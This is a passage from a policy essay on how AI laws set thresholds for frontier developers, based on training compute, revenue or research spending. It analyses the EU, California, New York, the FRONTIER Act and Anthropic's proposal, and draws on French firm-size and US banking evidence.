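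Developers also train models on synthetic data, meaning text or other material that a model has produced. The European Commission counts the computing used to generate this data, including any the developer throws away. If a model writes 100 samples and the developer keeps the best 10, all 100 count. Generating ten tokens for each one kept takes about 20 operations per parameter, assuming the model that generates them is as large as the one in training. Training on the kept token takes another 6, for a total of about 26, more than four times the 6 that the usual formula gives.

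The compute used to generate publicly accessible synthetic data does not count, because providers may be unable to distinguish that data from other public text. A company could therefore publish its own synthetic data and then train on it without counting the compute used to generate it. *Practical Principles* also exempts free public resources, but suggests counting anything the same developer released recently, for example in the six months before development began.

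### Reinforcement learning and failed runs

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a scoring system rewards the better attempts, and training adjusts the parameters to make similar attempts more likely. Generating the attempts may use most of the compute, so the formula based on training tokens gives too low a figure. A developer that counted only its first large training run would leave out this stage, and the threshold would cover too few models.

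In *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act*, a 2025 study for the Commission's research centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues say that such methods have weakened the link between a model's initial training and its capabilities. They recommend counting everything that directly contributes to changes in the deployed model's parameters, with specific exclusions. They had little evidence to draw on, since DeepSeek was the only company with reasoning models that had published details of its training methods or how it divided its computing.

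In its guidelines, the European Commission tells providers to count all computing that contributes to a model's capabilities. This seems to include the model's attempts at tasks during training, though the guidelines do not mention them. The count excludes computing used to train a separate model to score the attempts. It may also be too high, because a model can fail at a hard task thousands of times and learn very little.

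Failed runs are more contentious. Suppose a developer trains a model three times, using 4 × 10^24 operations each time, and discards the first two versions because of faults. It has used 1.2 × 10^25 operations in all, but the discarded versions improved the released model only through what the engineers learned from them. The Commission excludes computing that helps only "through lessons learnt by humans", such as exploratory research, so this developer would presumably count 4 × 10^24 and stay under the threshold. *Practical Principles* counts discarded attempts as part of the project, which would put the developer over the threshold.

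In this example the stricter rule counts too much, since it penalises a developer for bad luck. It makes more sense when a developer trains five versions at once and releases the best, because training the other four helped the developer find it. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI companies, has recommended leaving out discarded branches and counting only the end-to-end training. *Practical Principles* objects that developers could then hide large parts of their work. It would exempt work done solely to reduce risks to society, such as removing child abuse images from the training data, provided the developer justifies each exemption in an itemised, auditable report. The Commission similarly leaves out safety tests that do not make the model more capable.

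### Later modifications

Developers continue to train models after releasing them. The Commission treats everything a provider does to a model after its first large training run as part of the same model, so the model's total training compute keeps growing and may cross the threshold long after release. Providers whose first estimate was below 10^25 FLOP therefore have to keep tracking the total.

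The Commission treats a company that modifies somebody else's model as the provider of the modified model if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For the 405-billion-parameter model, that threshold would be about 1.3 × 10^25 operations. If the company can't determine or estimate the original compute, the threshold is a third of 10^25 operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 for any other. The new provider only has to document the modification, but it also takes on the systemic-risk duties if the original model posed systemic risk.

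This rule probably covers too few modifications. The European Commission admits that few modifications currently meet the threshold and calls the rule forward-looking. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* points out that a modest amount of extra training can substantially alter a very capable model. SB 1047 set fixed thresholds for modified models, 3 × 10^25 operations and $10 million, which would also have missed small changes.

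The one-third proportion can also leave nobody responsible. If one company trains a model with 9 × 10^24 operations and a second adds 2.9 × 10^24, the total is 1.19 × 10^25, which is over the threshold. But the first company never crossed the threshold, and the second used slightly less than a third of the original compute, so it does not ordinarily become a provider. The Commission could still designate the model if it learned of it.

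### How many models are over each threshold

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) cites the research group Epoch AI's count of 24 models above 10^25 operations at the end of 2024. The paper's median forecast is 165 by the end of 2028, with 81 of them above 10^26. The forecast is quite uncertain, with a 95th percentile of 306 models above 10^25 and 148 above 10^26. The paper's yearly growth rates imply a median of about 77 models above the European threshold of 10^25 at the end of 2026. Far more models are above the lower threshold of 10^23. Epoch AI had identified at least 201, with another 126 possible, according to the technology news site The Stack.

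Erben and colleagues think a compute threshold works best when it picks out the 10 to 20 most advanced models. The European threshold now covers more than that, and they recommend raising it to 10^26 and reviewing it periodically, according to Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. Ansari also reports that the compute behind leading models has doubled about every six months. At that pace it grows tenfold in 20 months, so a single change to the threshold would soon be out of date.

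The Commission has the power to make the change, and experts and EU governments had urged it to, but it had not committed to doing so by April 2026, according to Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026). An internal note described in LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) listed a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for the year.

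All these counts rest on estimates. Most companies with well-known commercial models do not publish their training compute, so outsiders estimate it from whatever information they can find. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found that the EU, the US and the UK all lacked an independent technical way to check the figures that companies report. Cloud companies' billing records would help, since they already show how many chips a customer used and for how long, but they do not cover developers that own their data centres. Erben and colleagues also suggest comparing the two methods of estimation and protecting whistleblowers.

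### The case for compute as a filter

Defenders of compute thresholds concede most of this. Pistillo and colleagues accept that better algorithms could greatly reduce the compute an advanced model needs. Like Heim and Koessler, they still want to use compute as a first filter, because a developer can estimate it before training and an inspector can check it afterwards. They add that training at the frontier costs millions of dollars, so a high threshold exempts universities and small companies. Erben and colleagues reach a similar view after finding that the other available metrics do worse.

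This is a good answer to the complaint that thresholds catch too much, since a provider with a harmless model above 10^25 only has some extra paperwork and can try to rebut the presumption. It is a weaker answer to the complaint that they catch too little, because nobody takes a closer look at a model below the threshold. In the EU, such a model may still fall under the systemic-risk duties because of its capabilities or because the Commission designates it, but the Commission first has to notice the model. Caputo doubts that regulators have the staff to examine every general-purpose model, and expects the 10^25 figure to matter more in practice than the word "presumption" suggests. If reasoning and distillation let many more companies build powerful models, the regulator will also find it harder to keep a list of the ones worth watching.

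Misclassifying a developer matters little if the developer only has to send a notification. But if the same number determined who paid for an accident, a rule about counting discarded training runs could determine whether an injured person received any money.

Pistillo and colleagues suggest that courts could use training compute, without any threshold, as evidence of whether a developer should have foreseen the harm. In the ammonia case, the neighbour's lawyer could argue that a company that spent $100 million on training a model should have expected it to find unplanned ways of cutting an electricity bill. Northfield could reply that its model was no larger than a dozen others that had never interfered with a leak alarm. The court would weigh the compute figure with the test record and other evidence, and would not have to decide whether it was just above or just below 10^26.

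## Measuring the company: revenue and research spending

A company's finances are in some ways easier to measure than its models. For example, a yearly research budget can include a failed training run without anyone having to decide whether the run improved the final model. Several American laws and bills add a test of the company's revenue or spending to the compute threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan would rely mainly on the company test.

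### The case for regulating the developer

Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that many risks of frontier AI depend on how a company runs its business, including its security, its staff and the models it uses internally. In one of their examples, a developer has a powerful model that can act on its own but has no secret knowledge of biological weapons, and a much weaker model that has this knowledge. A regulator who examined either model alone might find little to worry about, because the danger comes from combining them. In another, a developer uses a model internally to make money on the financial markets. The risk depends partly on the staff and the other software involved, which a rule about models would not cover.

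Ball and Ramakrishnan compare banks with drug companies. US regulators approve drugs one at a time, and a pill that has left the factory does not usually become more dangerous because of something the manufacturer does later. Regulators supervise the bank itself because a failure in its procedures can make its products risky overnight. Ball and Ramakrishnan think AI is more like banking, because attackers keep finding new ways to trick a system and its developer has to keep watching for them. The comparison simplifies a little, since drug makers also have to track side effects after a sale, but it explains why they think one check before release is not enough.

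A company-based rule also avoids having to define a new model. Developers adjust their models constantly, so a law that requires a report on every new one has to specify how much change makes a model new. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* partly leaves this to the company, by requiring each large developer to explain in its safety framework how it decides that a model has changed enough to need another report. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest requiring disclosures at regular intervals, plus an extra one when a company makes a decision likely to add major capabilities, whether or not it calls the result a new model.

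They also argue that companies change more slowly than models. By their count, only five to ten US firms work at the frontier, and a legislator with no technical training can follow what those firms spend. A company's finances can still change very fast. Evans (2026), a technology analyst, reports that Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $47 billion by about the middle of 2026. But a regulator mostly needs to know which companies are above the threshold, and that list can stay the same while their revenue grows.

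The $1 billion threshold in Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample statute applies to yearly spending on advanced models, trained on large and varied data, that could perform a wide range of intellectual tasks. A bank could therefore spend $2 billion on fraud detection software and stay outside the rule. They call the wording illustrative and take no position on which duties should follow, but say these could range from publishing reports to the constant inspection that nuclear plants face.

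### Why a start-up investor prefers revenue

The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz prefers revenue to research spending or training cost. It has a direct interest because it invests in AI start-ups that often spend heavily for years before they sell much. The investor Guido Appenzeller and the firm's head of AI policy, Matt Perault, explain its reasons in *What Counts as an AI Startup?*

One of the tests they criticize is New York's original one. According to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), it covered developers that spent more than $5 million on computing for a single frontier model and more than $100 million in total. Appenzeller says that start-ups often take an open model, whose parameters anyone can download, and train it further, for example on legal texts. Because they don't know what the original developer spent, they may not know whether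 they are over the threshold. Perault adds that some of these tests set no time limit on the spending they count, so any company that keeps training models will eventually pass $100 million. Appenzeller has seen start-ups spend that much in their first 12 months.

A yearly revenue test avoids these problems. Appenzeller and Perault also treat revenue as a sign that a company can afford to comply. Appenzeller describes a typical start-up as perhaps seven people, most with doctorates in computer science and none with a legal background. A company with $500 million in revenue probably has lawyers already. They admit exceptions, such as a company with only tens of staff that reached an annual revenue rate of $500 million after about 15 months of sales. Perault says that California's law would put that company in the same category as Google. That is true only if the company has also trained a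 model with more than 10^26 operations, because the revenue test applies only to frontier developers.

The argument about affordability doesn't hold for companies with little revenue but plenty of investment. Appenzeller says that a couple of doctoral students can sometimes raise more than $100 million. A revenue test exempts such a company however much it has raised, even though it can pay lawyers with investors' money. Revenue is also a poor measure of danger. Appenzeller doubts that larger models are riskier, because a small model trained on a narrow subject can know that subject well. If he is right, revenue is an even worse measure of risk than compute, since it depends on sales as well as on what the model can do. Both men prefer laws against harmful uses, which would apply to companies of every size, but they see a revenue threshold as the better option if legislators insist on regulating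 development.

New York has since replaced its training-cost test with California's $500 million revenue test. California's threshold was originally $100 million, and a state Assembly committee analysis lists the increase among the changes that addressed opponents' concerns.

### The tests side by side

The table below gives the main wording of each company test. The first row follows California's SB 53 as DLA Piper (2025) quotes it. New York's act has the same test with the figure written out in words. The two federal tiers come from the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte. Anthropic (2026), which develops the Claude models, published its own proposal in June.

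| Test | Training operations | Revenue | Spending on AI | Condition | Period |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California and New York, "large frontier developer" | over 10^26 | "annual gross revenues in excess of $500 million" | no test | revenue | "the preceding calendar year" |
| FRONTIER Act, "large frontier developer" | over 10^26 | "gross revenues in excess of $50,000,000" | "not less than $1,000,000,000 in AI-related development expenditures" | both | "the preceding 36-month period" |
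| FRONTIER Act, "very large frontier developer" | over 10^26 | "gross revenues in excess of $5,000,000,000" | "not less than $10,000,000,000 in AI-related development expenditures" | both | "the preceding 36-month period" |
| Anthropic | over 10^25 | "more than $500 million in annual AI-derived revenue" | "more than $1 billion per year on AI research and development" | either | a year |
| Ball and Ramakrishnan | no test | no test | "more than $1 billion" | spending | "the prior calendar year", or planned for the current one |

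The FRONTIER Act's $1 billion spending threshold covers three years, so it averages $333 million a year, a third of what the other two spending tests require. Its $50 million revenue threshold, also over three years, averages less than $17 million a year. The spending total includes security and evaluation as well as training, so paying for safety tests moves a developer closer to the threshold. It also includes spending on AI of every kind, not only general-purpose models.

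Anthropic earlier proposed thresholds of about $100 million in yearly revenue or about $1 billion in research or capital spending, according to PPC Land's *Anthropic proposes new transparency framework for frontier AI models*. The company has since raised the revenue figure fivefold and dropped capital spending, such as the cost of building data centres, as a separate trigger. Anthropic exceeds its own threshold many times over, while some smaller rivals would not be covered. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) reports that Anthropic has shared with members of Congress a draft federal bill based on the June proposal.

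### Four invented companies

Four invented companies show how differently these tests work. Each has the figures for affiliates already included.

Tarn is a research laboratory with no revenue. It spent $2 billion on AI research last year, its first, and plans to spend the same this year. It has trained a model using 3 × 10^26 operations.

Holloway sells groceries, insurance and tractors, and earns $80 billion a year. Its AI unit spends $200 million a year and sells $40 million worth of AI services. The unit has trained one general-purpose model, using 1.2 × 10^26 operations.

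Docket, a start-up, takes an open model that another company trained with 2 × 10^26 operations and fine-tunes it for lawyers, using 10^24 operations to train it further on legal material. Docket earns $10 million a year and spends $15 million on development.

Varga is a foreign laboratory that has trained a model with 2 × 10^26 operations and offers it to American customers. It reports revenue of $300 million for last year and $500 million over three years. It spent $900 million on AI research last year and $1.6 billion over three years, and plans to spend another $900 million this year.

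| Company | California and New York | FRONTIER Act, large | FRONTIER Act, very large | Anthropic | Ball and Ramakrishnan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tarn | escapes | escapes | escapes | covered | covered |
| Holloway | covered | escapes | escapes | escapes | escapes |
| Docket | escapes | escapes | escapes | escapes | escapes |
| Varga | escapes | covered | escapes | escapes | escapes |

Tarn avoids the higher tiers in the state laws and the federal bill because it sells nothing, though it spends more on AI than any of the others. It still has the lighter duties of a frontier developer. However, the FRONTIER Act does not define "gross revenues", so interest might count. If it does, and Tarn keeps $2 billion in the bank at 4%, the $80 million it receives each year makes it a large frontier developer.

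The state laws cover Holloway because they count all its revenue, including grocery sales. If its AI unit had stopped training at 9 × 10^25 operations, the state laws would not cover the group, whatever it earned. Anthropic's test counts only AI-derived revenue, which helps companies like Holloway, but the proposal does not define the term. If the model sets prices in Holloway's supermarkets and raises their sales by $600 million, lawyers could argue either way about whether that money is AI-derived.

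Docket meets none of the company tests, and it may not be a frontier developer at all. New York counts the original training towards the total for a fine-tuned model, and JD Supra's *California SB 53* describes California's count as cumulative too. By that count, Docket's model took 2.01 × 10^26 operations and is a frontier model. But New York's definition of a frontier developer also requires that the person "has used, or intends to use" enough computing to pass the threshold, and Docket has used only a hundredth of the threshold amount. On this reading, it could grow to $600 million in revenue without taking on any duties. The FRONTIER Act lacks New York's phrase about the person's own use, so a regulator would have more scope to count the original developer's operations against Docket.

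Varga falls under the FRONTIER Act's large tier because the tier is based on three years of spending and requires very little revenue. It falls just short of the two tests that require more than $1 billion in a single year. An American regulator might not be able to collect a fine from Varga, especially if it has no property in the United States.

### Affiliates and accounting

Counting affiliates can immediately change these results. If a carmaker with $20 billion in yearly revenue bought control of Tarn through a holding company, Tarn would become a large frontier developer under state law, because the carmaker's revenue would now count. If the carmaker had also spent $9 billion on self-driving software over the past three years, the two companies would have $11 billion in combined AI-related spending. The FRONTIER Act would then treat Tarn as a very large frontier developer, even though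 most of that spending was unrelated to frontier models.

The holding company matters because the FRONTIER Act's definition of an affiliate mentions only control "through an intermediary". Read literally, it would leave out a carmaker that owned Tarn directly. This is probably a drafting mistake, but Tarn's lawyers could argue for the literal reading. The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) counts both direct and indirect control. Neither Anthropic's proposal nor the sample statute by Ball and Ramakrishnan has an affiliate clause.

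A revenue test also depends on how a company counts its revenue. Evans notes that Anthropic reports revenue before it pays the partners that run its models for customers, while OpenAI reports what is left after such payments. Both companies earn so much that the difference cannot affect whether they pass a $500 million test, but it could affect whether Varga does. If Varga's customers paid $550 million last year through cloud companies that kept $250 million, Varga would report $300 million under OpenAI's method and $550 million under Anthropic's. The term "gross revenues" fits the larger figure better, but New York's act does not define it.

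The FRONTIER Act deals with the equivalent problem for spending. It counts money spent on AI development whether a company expenses it immediately or spreads it over several years, so a developer cannot get under the threshold by changing its accounting method. Somebody still has to decide which costs are "attributable" to AI. If half of Holloway's engineers divide their time between AI and tractors, for example, its accountants will have to split those engineers' salaries.

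### Look-back periods

A test based on the previous calendar year's revenue can be slow to cover a growing company. Suppose a developer that has already trained a frontier model begins selling it in October 2026, and its monthly sales rise steadily to $42 million in December 2027. After 15 months, it has an annual rate of about $500 million, like the company that Appenzeller describes, but its revenue for 2027 is about $320 million. If sales stay at $42 million a month, its revenue for 2028 is $504 million, and it becomes a large frontier developer in January 2029, a year after it reached the annual rate.

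The FRONTIER Act applies its test on the first day of each month, using figures from the preceding 36 months. A laboratory that spends $30 million a month, or $360 million a year, passes $1 billion in its 34th month and moves up a tier at the start of the next, provided it has enough revenue. The long window also keeps a developer above the spending threshold after its spending stops. One that spends $1 billion in 2027 and nothing afterwards stays above it until early 2030, when its models may still be in use and worth stealing.

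Of the five tests, only the one in the sample statute by Ball and Ramakrishnan expressly counts planned spending. It would have covered Tarn from the first day of its first year, before Tarn trained anything, because Tarn already planned to spend $2 billion. But a plan is easier to change or describe vaguely than a bill the company has already paid, and a regulator would need to see internal budgets to check the plan.

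### Requiring both conditions or either

A company that meets only one of the two conditions, revenue or spending, is covered by a law that requires either but not by a law that requires both. If Anthropic had written "and" between its two figures, Tarn would not have been covered. If the FRONTIER Act had used "or" for its large tier, it would have covered Tarn for its spending and Holloway for its revenue.

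The requirement to meet both the revenue and spending thresholds helps to explain why the bill's revenue figure can be so low. If meeting either were enough, a revenue threshold of $50 million over three years would cover almost any frontier developer with a product. Because both are required, the low revenue figure mostly exempts laboratories that have not started selling, and the spending figure separates large companies from small ones. The bill's sponsors may have wanted to spare research groups with no income, but a laboratory like Tarn could qualify for the same exemption with a budget of billions.

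Ball and Ramakrishnan mention both forms, as well as a mixture of the company and model approaches, in which training one model over a compute threshold would bring the whole company under the rules. They think this mixture could be a sensible intermediate step, though it would keep some of the drawbacks of measuring compute. California and New York do something similar, but add a revenue test for the heavier duties.

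### Changing the numbers

Dollar thresholds go out of date more slowly than compute thresholds. Appenzeller says that AI chips became about a thousand times faster in ten years. After ten years of 3% inflation, $500 million would buy what about $370 million buys today. Anthropic's revenue threshold is adjusted for inflation, so it would keep its value.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) says that any threshold that triggers an audit must be adjustable, since a metric that works today may not work as well in a year. The laws and bills differ over who should have the power to adjust thresholds. An earlier version of SB 53 allowed California's Attorney General to adjust the definition of a covered developer by regulation. According to the California Assembly committee's analysis, legislators removed this power to address opponents' concerns. Yearly recommendations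 from the Department of Technology replaced it.

The FRONTIER Act would let a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security raise the thresholds but not lower them. The official would review the compute, revenue and spending figures at least every two years, and any increase would take effect at least 180 days after publication. The official must set the thresholds so that they cover the developers whose activities present catastrophic risk and leave out the rest, but could not always do so by raising them. If better algorithms let a company with a $200 million budget build a dangerous model, the figures would need to be lowered, and only Congress could do that.

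The restriction protects small companies from an official who wants to regulate more of them, but a mistaken increase would be hard to undo and could affect several duties at once. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* explains that each higher tier carries all the duties of the tiers below it. A company that drops out of the very large tier keeps the large tier's duties, but a higher compute threshold could remove it from every tier. Anthropic proposes that an agency review the criteria at least once a year, with procedural and judicial safeguards against overly broad discretion, and does not limit the review to increases.

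Brundage and colleagues suggest another way to reduce mistakes, which is to let technically knowledgeable regulators grant quick exemptions. That would help a company like Holloway if its model turned out to be harmless, but it would do nothing about a dangerous company below the threshold, which has no reason to request an exemption.

### Small companies with strong models

A single model costs far less than most of these company thresholds. At $2 per chip-hour, the price used earlier, $300 million buys enough computing to train a model with about 2.7 × 10^26 operations. A company could spend that much in its first year and stay below every spending threshold in the table, and if it sold little, it would fall below the revenue thresholds too. Its model would be nearly as large as Tarn's, on about a seventh of Tarn's budget.

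DeepSeek is the usual example of a small developer with a strong model, and Bommasani and colleagues cited it in 2025 when they advised against generic company tests. It is no longer obviously small. Cravath's *AI Industry Developments Newsletter June 2026* (2026) reports that it raised $7.4 billion in its first funding round, at a valuation of over $50 billion. Money raised is neither revenue nor research spending, so it counts under none of the tests until DeepSeek spends it. Spending the whole sum on AI development over three years would average nearly $2.5 billion a year, enough to pass both of the $1 billion yearly tests and the spending part of the FRONTIER Act's large tier, but not to reach the $10 billion needed for the very large tier. This partly supports Ball and Ramakrishnan's view that working at the frontier costs hundreds of millions or billions of dollars, though a company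 that catches up once need not stay there.

A small company can be dangerous even if its models trail the leaders'. Brundage and colleagues define frontier AI as general-purpose models and systems no more than a year behind the best, judged by their performance on tests of general capability. That definition includes a developer ten months behind, however little it earns. Suppose that in January the leading model becomes able to help an amateur make a weapon, and in November the small developer catches up with that January model. The amateur can then use the small developer's model, even if the leaders have moved well ahead.

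Open models make this harder to control. If Varga publishes its model's parameters, Docket can download them and fine-tune the model cheaply, with no research budget, and a company test can reach only Varga. Ball and Ramakrishnan say they have no very good answer to this problem. They would still regulate the leading developers, whose models may pose risks that older ones do not, such as sophisticated deception during training. If a manageable number of companies behind the frontier built models with a particular danger, a separate company-based rule might cover them. If the models spread further, governments might consider restricting possession of them, but Ball and Ramakrishnan worry about personal liberty and doubt that such restrictions would work without close international cooperation.

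They have more confidence in preparing critical infrastructure for attacks. In the second part of its framework, Anthropic similarly recommends public investment in defences against biological and cyber attacks, wherever the capability comes from. These would help against Docket's customers as well as Tarn's, but Anthropic says the most important defences take years to build.

The company test may help provide some of that time. Ball and Ramakrishnan want regulation to give governments and the public early evidence about dangerous capabilities, and the leading developers will usually encounter these first. If small developers are about ten months behind, a leader that reports a new capability promptly gives everyone else up to ten months to prepare. The warning is shorter if the leader discovers the capability late, and there may be none if a small developer develops it first by training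 a narrow model on unusual data.

A threshold based on what models can do would cover both kinds of small developer. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a law could apply to developers that meet any one of several thresholds, one for general capability and others for specific risks. Anthropic says that a capability threshold may make sense as the computing needed for a dangerous model falls. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that such a threshold would discourage developers from looking for dangerous capabilities, since finding one would bring them under the law. A legislature could require every frontier developer to run capability tests, but it would then have to decide how much testing a seven-person company can manage.

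Early warning is a much stronger reason to limit testing and disclosure duties to large developers than to limit liability to them. If Docket's fine-tuned model injured somebody, a report that a larger company had published on the same danger ten months earlier would do little for the victim, and a statute that made only large developers liable would give the victim no claim against Docket.

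## How companies respond to a size threshold

A company near a size threshold can change its size, or the size it reports. It might stop hiring, postpone a sale or split in two. It might also lobby the legislature to move the threshold. AI thresholds are too new, and cover too few firms, to show which of these responses developers will choose. There is more evidence from French labour law, American banking law and the EU's rules for online platforms.

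### French firms with 49 employees

Garicano, Lelarge and van Reenen (2016), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, studied French firms using their tax returns from 1995 to 2007. In those years, a firm that reached 50 employees had to set up a works council, which represents staff to management, with a budget of at least 0.3% of payroll. It also had to form a health and safety committee, share profits with its staff and report all its labour contracts to the authorities every month. Its liability for workplace accidents also rose.

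In most countries the number of firms falls smoothly as size increases, and forms a straight line on a graph with logarithmic axes. In France the line breaks at 50 employees. There are too many firms just below that size and too few from 50 to about 58, after which the line resumes lower down with the same slope. Garicano and colleagues interpret the excess and the gap as signs that some firms limit their hiring to stay below 50. They interpret the lower line as a sign that the duties add a cost per worker for larger firms, which therefore employ fewer people.

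To turn this into money, they use a model in which better managers run larger firms. A manager is indifferent between staying at 49 workers and growing to *n* workers when

αf(49) − 49w = αf(n) − τwn − F

where α is the manager's ability, αf(n) the output that this manager gets from *n* workers, and w the wage. The duties multiply the wage by τ and add a fixed cost F. Less able managers than this one stay at 49 or below, and abler ones grow.

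The main estimate of τ is 1.023, equivalent to a 2.3% tax on labour. The estimate of F, the fixed cost, is negative, at about 94% of one worker's wage. A possible explanation given in the study is that the compulsory record-keeping helped firms organise their staff. At 50 workers the 2.3% adds up to 115% of one wage, so after subtracting the 94%, a firm that crosses the threshold still loses about a fifth of a wage, and the loss grows with each new worker.

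The study estimates that the whole economy loses 3.4% of GDP if wages can fall only part of the way, and 1.3% if they can fall freely. When wages can fall only part of the way, much of the loss comes from unemployment, with about 140,000 fewer jobs. When they can fall freely, nearly all of it is what firms spend on complying, and the output lost because too many people work in small firms is only about 0.02% of GDP. So with flexible wages, how much France loses depends on whether works councils and safety committees are worth their cost. Garicano and colleagues doubt that workers value them, since wages are no lower just above the threshold, but accept that fewer accidents would also save public money. An earlier draft of the study gave losses of under 1% with flexible wages and over 5% with rigid ones.

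### Firms that report 49 employees and have 52

Employers supplied the employee numbers in those tax returns. Askenazy, Breda and colleagues (2022), in *Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees*, recounted the workers from payroll records, where employers face heavy fines for mistakes, and found that the spike at 49 disappeared.

The share of firms that under-reported their headcount jumped from about 50% to 70% at the threshold of 50 workers. Firms at or just above the threshold were especially likely to declare exactly 49. Under-reporting was fairly safe, because a wrong headcount on a tax return brought no tax penalty and the number that counted under labour law was hard to calculate. A union looking for firms without a works council could usually see only the declared figure. The share of firms with a council rose from about 25% to 60% as declared size passed 49,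 but hardly changed as real size passed 50. Firms that under-reported later grew about as fast as the others.

Garicano and colleagues had considered whether firms were misreporting their size and thought this could not explain much. They wrote that employers risked fines and prison, and that France had 2,190 inspectors, about one for every 100 firms with ten or more workers. Firms near the threshold also invested more per worker and had their staff work longer, about 1,710 hours a year when the researchers would have expected 1,650. The firms had no reason to falsify those figures. The researchers found a similar cost when they used payroll data, because their estimate depends more on the drop in the line than on the spike.

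This means part of the result still holds, but the works council figures are a harder problem. If many firms with more than 50 workers ignore the duties, a model that assumes they all comply cannot measure the cost of complying.

Researchers also disagree about the type of cost. *Size-Dependent Regulations, Firm Size Distribution, and Reallocation* (Gourio and Roys, 2012) models the French rules as a payroll tax plus a one-off cost that a firm pays the first time it reaches 50 employees. A one-off cost should not deter a firm that has already paid it. Yet Garicano and colleagues found that firms that had passed 50 in the previous five years still clustered at 49, which suggests that the yearly costs matter more, although these firms may instead have learned to under-report their headcount. In AI law, writing the first safety framework is mostly a one-off cost, while updates, incident reports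 and audits are recurring costs.

*The Impact of Regulation on Innovation*, by Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen, uses patents to measure innovation by French firms. When export markets grew, firms generally innovated more, but those just below the 50-worker threshold responded much less. The paper estimates that the rules reduced innovation across the economy by 5.7%, enough to cut yearly growth from 1.7% to 1.6%, and reduced welfare by the equivalent of at least 2.2% of consumption. The rules discouraged only small improvements, because a firm with a radical idea could expect to grow far beyond 50 workers and the cost of crossing the threshold mattered less to it.

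Aghion and colleagues think the French spike is unusually visible because France enforces its labour laws strictly, but Askenazy and colleagues attribute it to weak enforcement. The payroll evidence from Askenazy and colleagues is more direct, and it suggests that the estimates of lost growth are stated with too much confidence.

For AI, a threshold may affect what companies report more than how much they grow. Toner and Fist give a similar example from US finance, where banks must report transactions above $10,000 and many customers split large payments into smaller ones. They expected strict duties tied to training compute to encourage similar creative accounting. Training compute is like the French headcount in that developers report it themselves and outsiders have trouble verifying it. Revenue is harder to misstate because auditors, investors and tax authorities all check it.

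### When it pays to stay small

If compliance has a fixed yearly cost, a company gains by staying under the threshold when

profit margin × extra revenue < cost of compliance

Suppose a developer has $500 million in yearly revenue, keeps 20% of any extra sales as profit, and would pay $5 million a year to comply once it passed $500 million. If it grew to $510 million, it would earn $2 million more but spend $5 million on compliance, leaving it $3 million worse off. It would break even at $525 million, because 20% of the extra $25 million is $5 million. At $600 million, it would gain $15 million a year after paying for compliance. Only a company that expects to end up between $500 million and $525 million has a reason to limit its growth.

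Much depends on the margin. At 50% the break-even point is $510 million, and at 5% it is $600 million.

The cost of crossing a threshold can also jump sharply if the new duties cover the part of the firm below it. Garicano and colleagues give the example of the US Affordable Care Act, under which a firm with more than 50 full-time employees that offers no health insurance can owe $2,000 for each employee beyond the first 30. Hiring the 51st person can therefore cost $42,000. If the exemption covered the first 50, the same hire would cost $2,000. An AI law cannot easily exempt everything below the threshold in this way, because a developer cannot write a safety framework for only the part of its business above $500 million.

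A fast-growing AI developer will rarely have revenue in the range where staying under the threshold is profitable. One that doubles its revenue every year might report $300 million one year and $600 million the next. To stay at $500 million, it would have to turn away $100 million in sales and give up $20 million in profit to save $5 million. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose about fivefold in roughly half a year. At that pace, it would grow from $500 million to $525 million in under a week.

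Many developers also lose money, so their current profit margin is the wrong measure. If investors value a company at 20 times its revenue, an extra $25 million in sales adds $500 million to its value, and its managers are unlikely to give that up to avoid $5 million in legal and testing costs. The condition matters more for a developer whose growth has stalled or whose investors have stopped funding it.

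Such a company has cheaper options than refusing customers. If it expects revenue of $503 million for the calendar year, it can delay a $4 million project from December to January and avoid a year of duties by waiting a few weeks. The $4 million would then count toward the next year's revenue, so the delay works best for a company that expects the next year to be bad. A legislature could prevent this by averaging revenue over several years, but a company with rising revenue would then stay exempt for longer.

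Askenazy and colleagues report that a 2019 French law made some obligations, including profit-sharing, apply only after a firm had exceeded the size threshold for five years in a row. A firm that hires extra people for one busy season therefore does not take on these obligations. Under the same rule, an AI developer that first passed $500 million in 2025 would have no large-developer duties until 2030.

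Staying below a compute threshold is an easier choice for developers, because they plan training runs in advance. A run that stops at 9.9 × 10^25 operations produces a model hardly weaker than one that goes slightly past 10^26, and the developer avoids all the duties, at least for that model. This might be worth doing for a company with no plans to train anything larger. Researchers would struggle to detect it, though, because outside estimates of compute are too rough to show whether a run stopped just short of the threshold.

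Liability changes the calculation more than paperwork does. Suppose a law also made only large developers pay for certain disasters, and our developer estimated a 1% chance each year of a disaster that would cost it $1 billion. That adds an expected $10 million a year to the $5 million and moves the break-even point from $525 million to $575 million. The risk probably also grows with the number of customers, so every later expansion would increase the expected cost, much like the French tax on each worker. A company with few assets might care less, because it would go bankrupt long before it had paid $1 billion.

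### The bank that grew in the gap

Banks have often responded to a threshold by trying to get it changed. After the financial crisis of 2008, the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 placed stricter rules on US banks with at least $50 billion in assets. The rules required yearly stress tests (simulations of how a bank would cope with a crisis), higher standards for capital and ready cash, and a "living will" for winding the bank up if it failed, according to WGRZ, a television station in Buffalo. In 2015 Greg Becker, the chief executive of Silicon Valley Bank (SVB), urged the government to raise the threshold, according to Fortune (2023).

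Congress raised the asset threshold for stricter bank regulation to $250 billion in May 2018, when Silicon Valley Bank had just passed $50 billion. By early 2022 the bank had grown to $220 billion, still below the new threshold. It failed on 10 March 2023. The failure was expected to cost the federal deposit insurance fund more than $16 billion, according to the trade newspaper American Banker.

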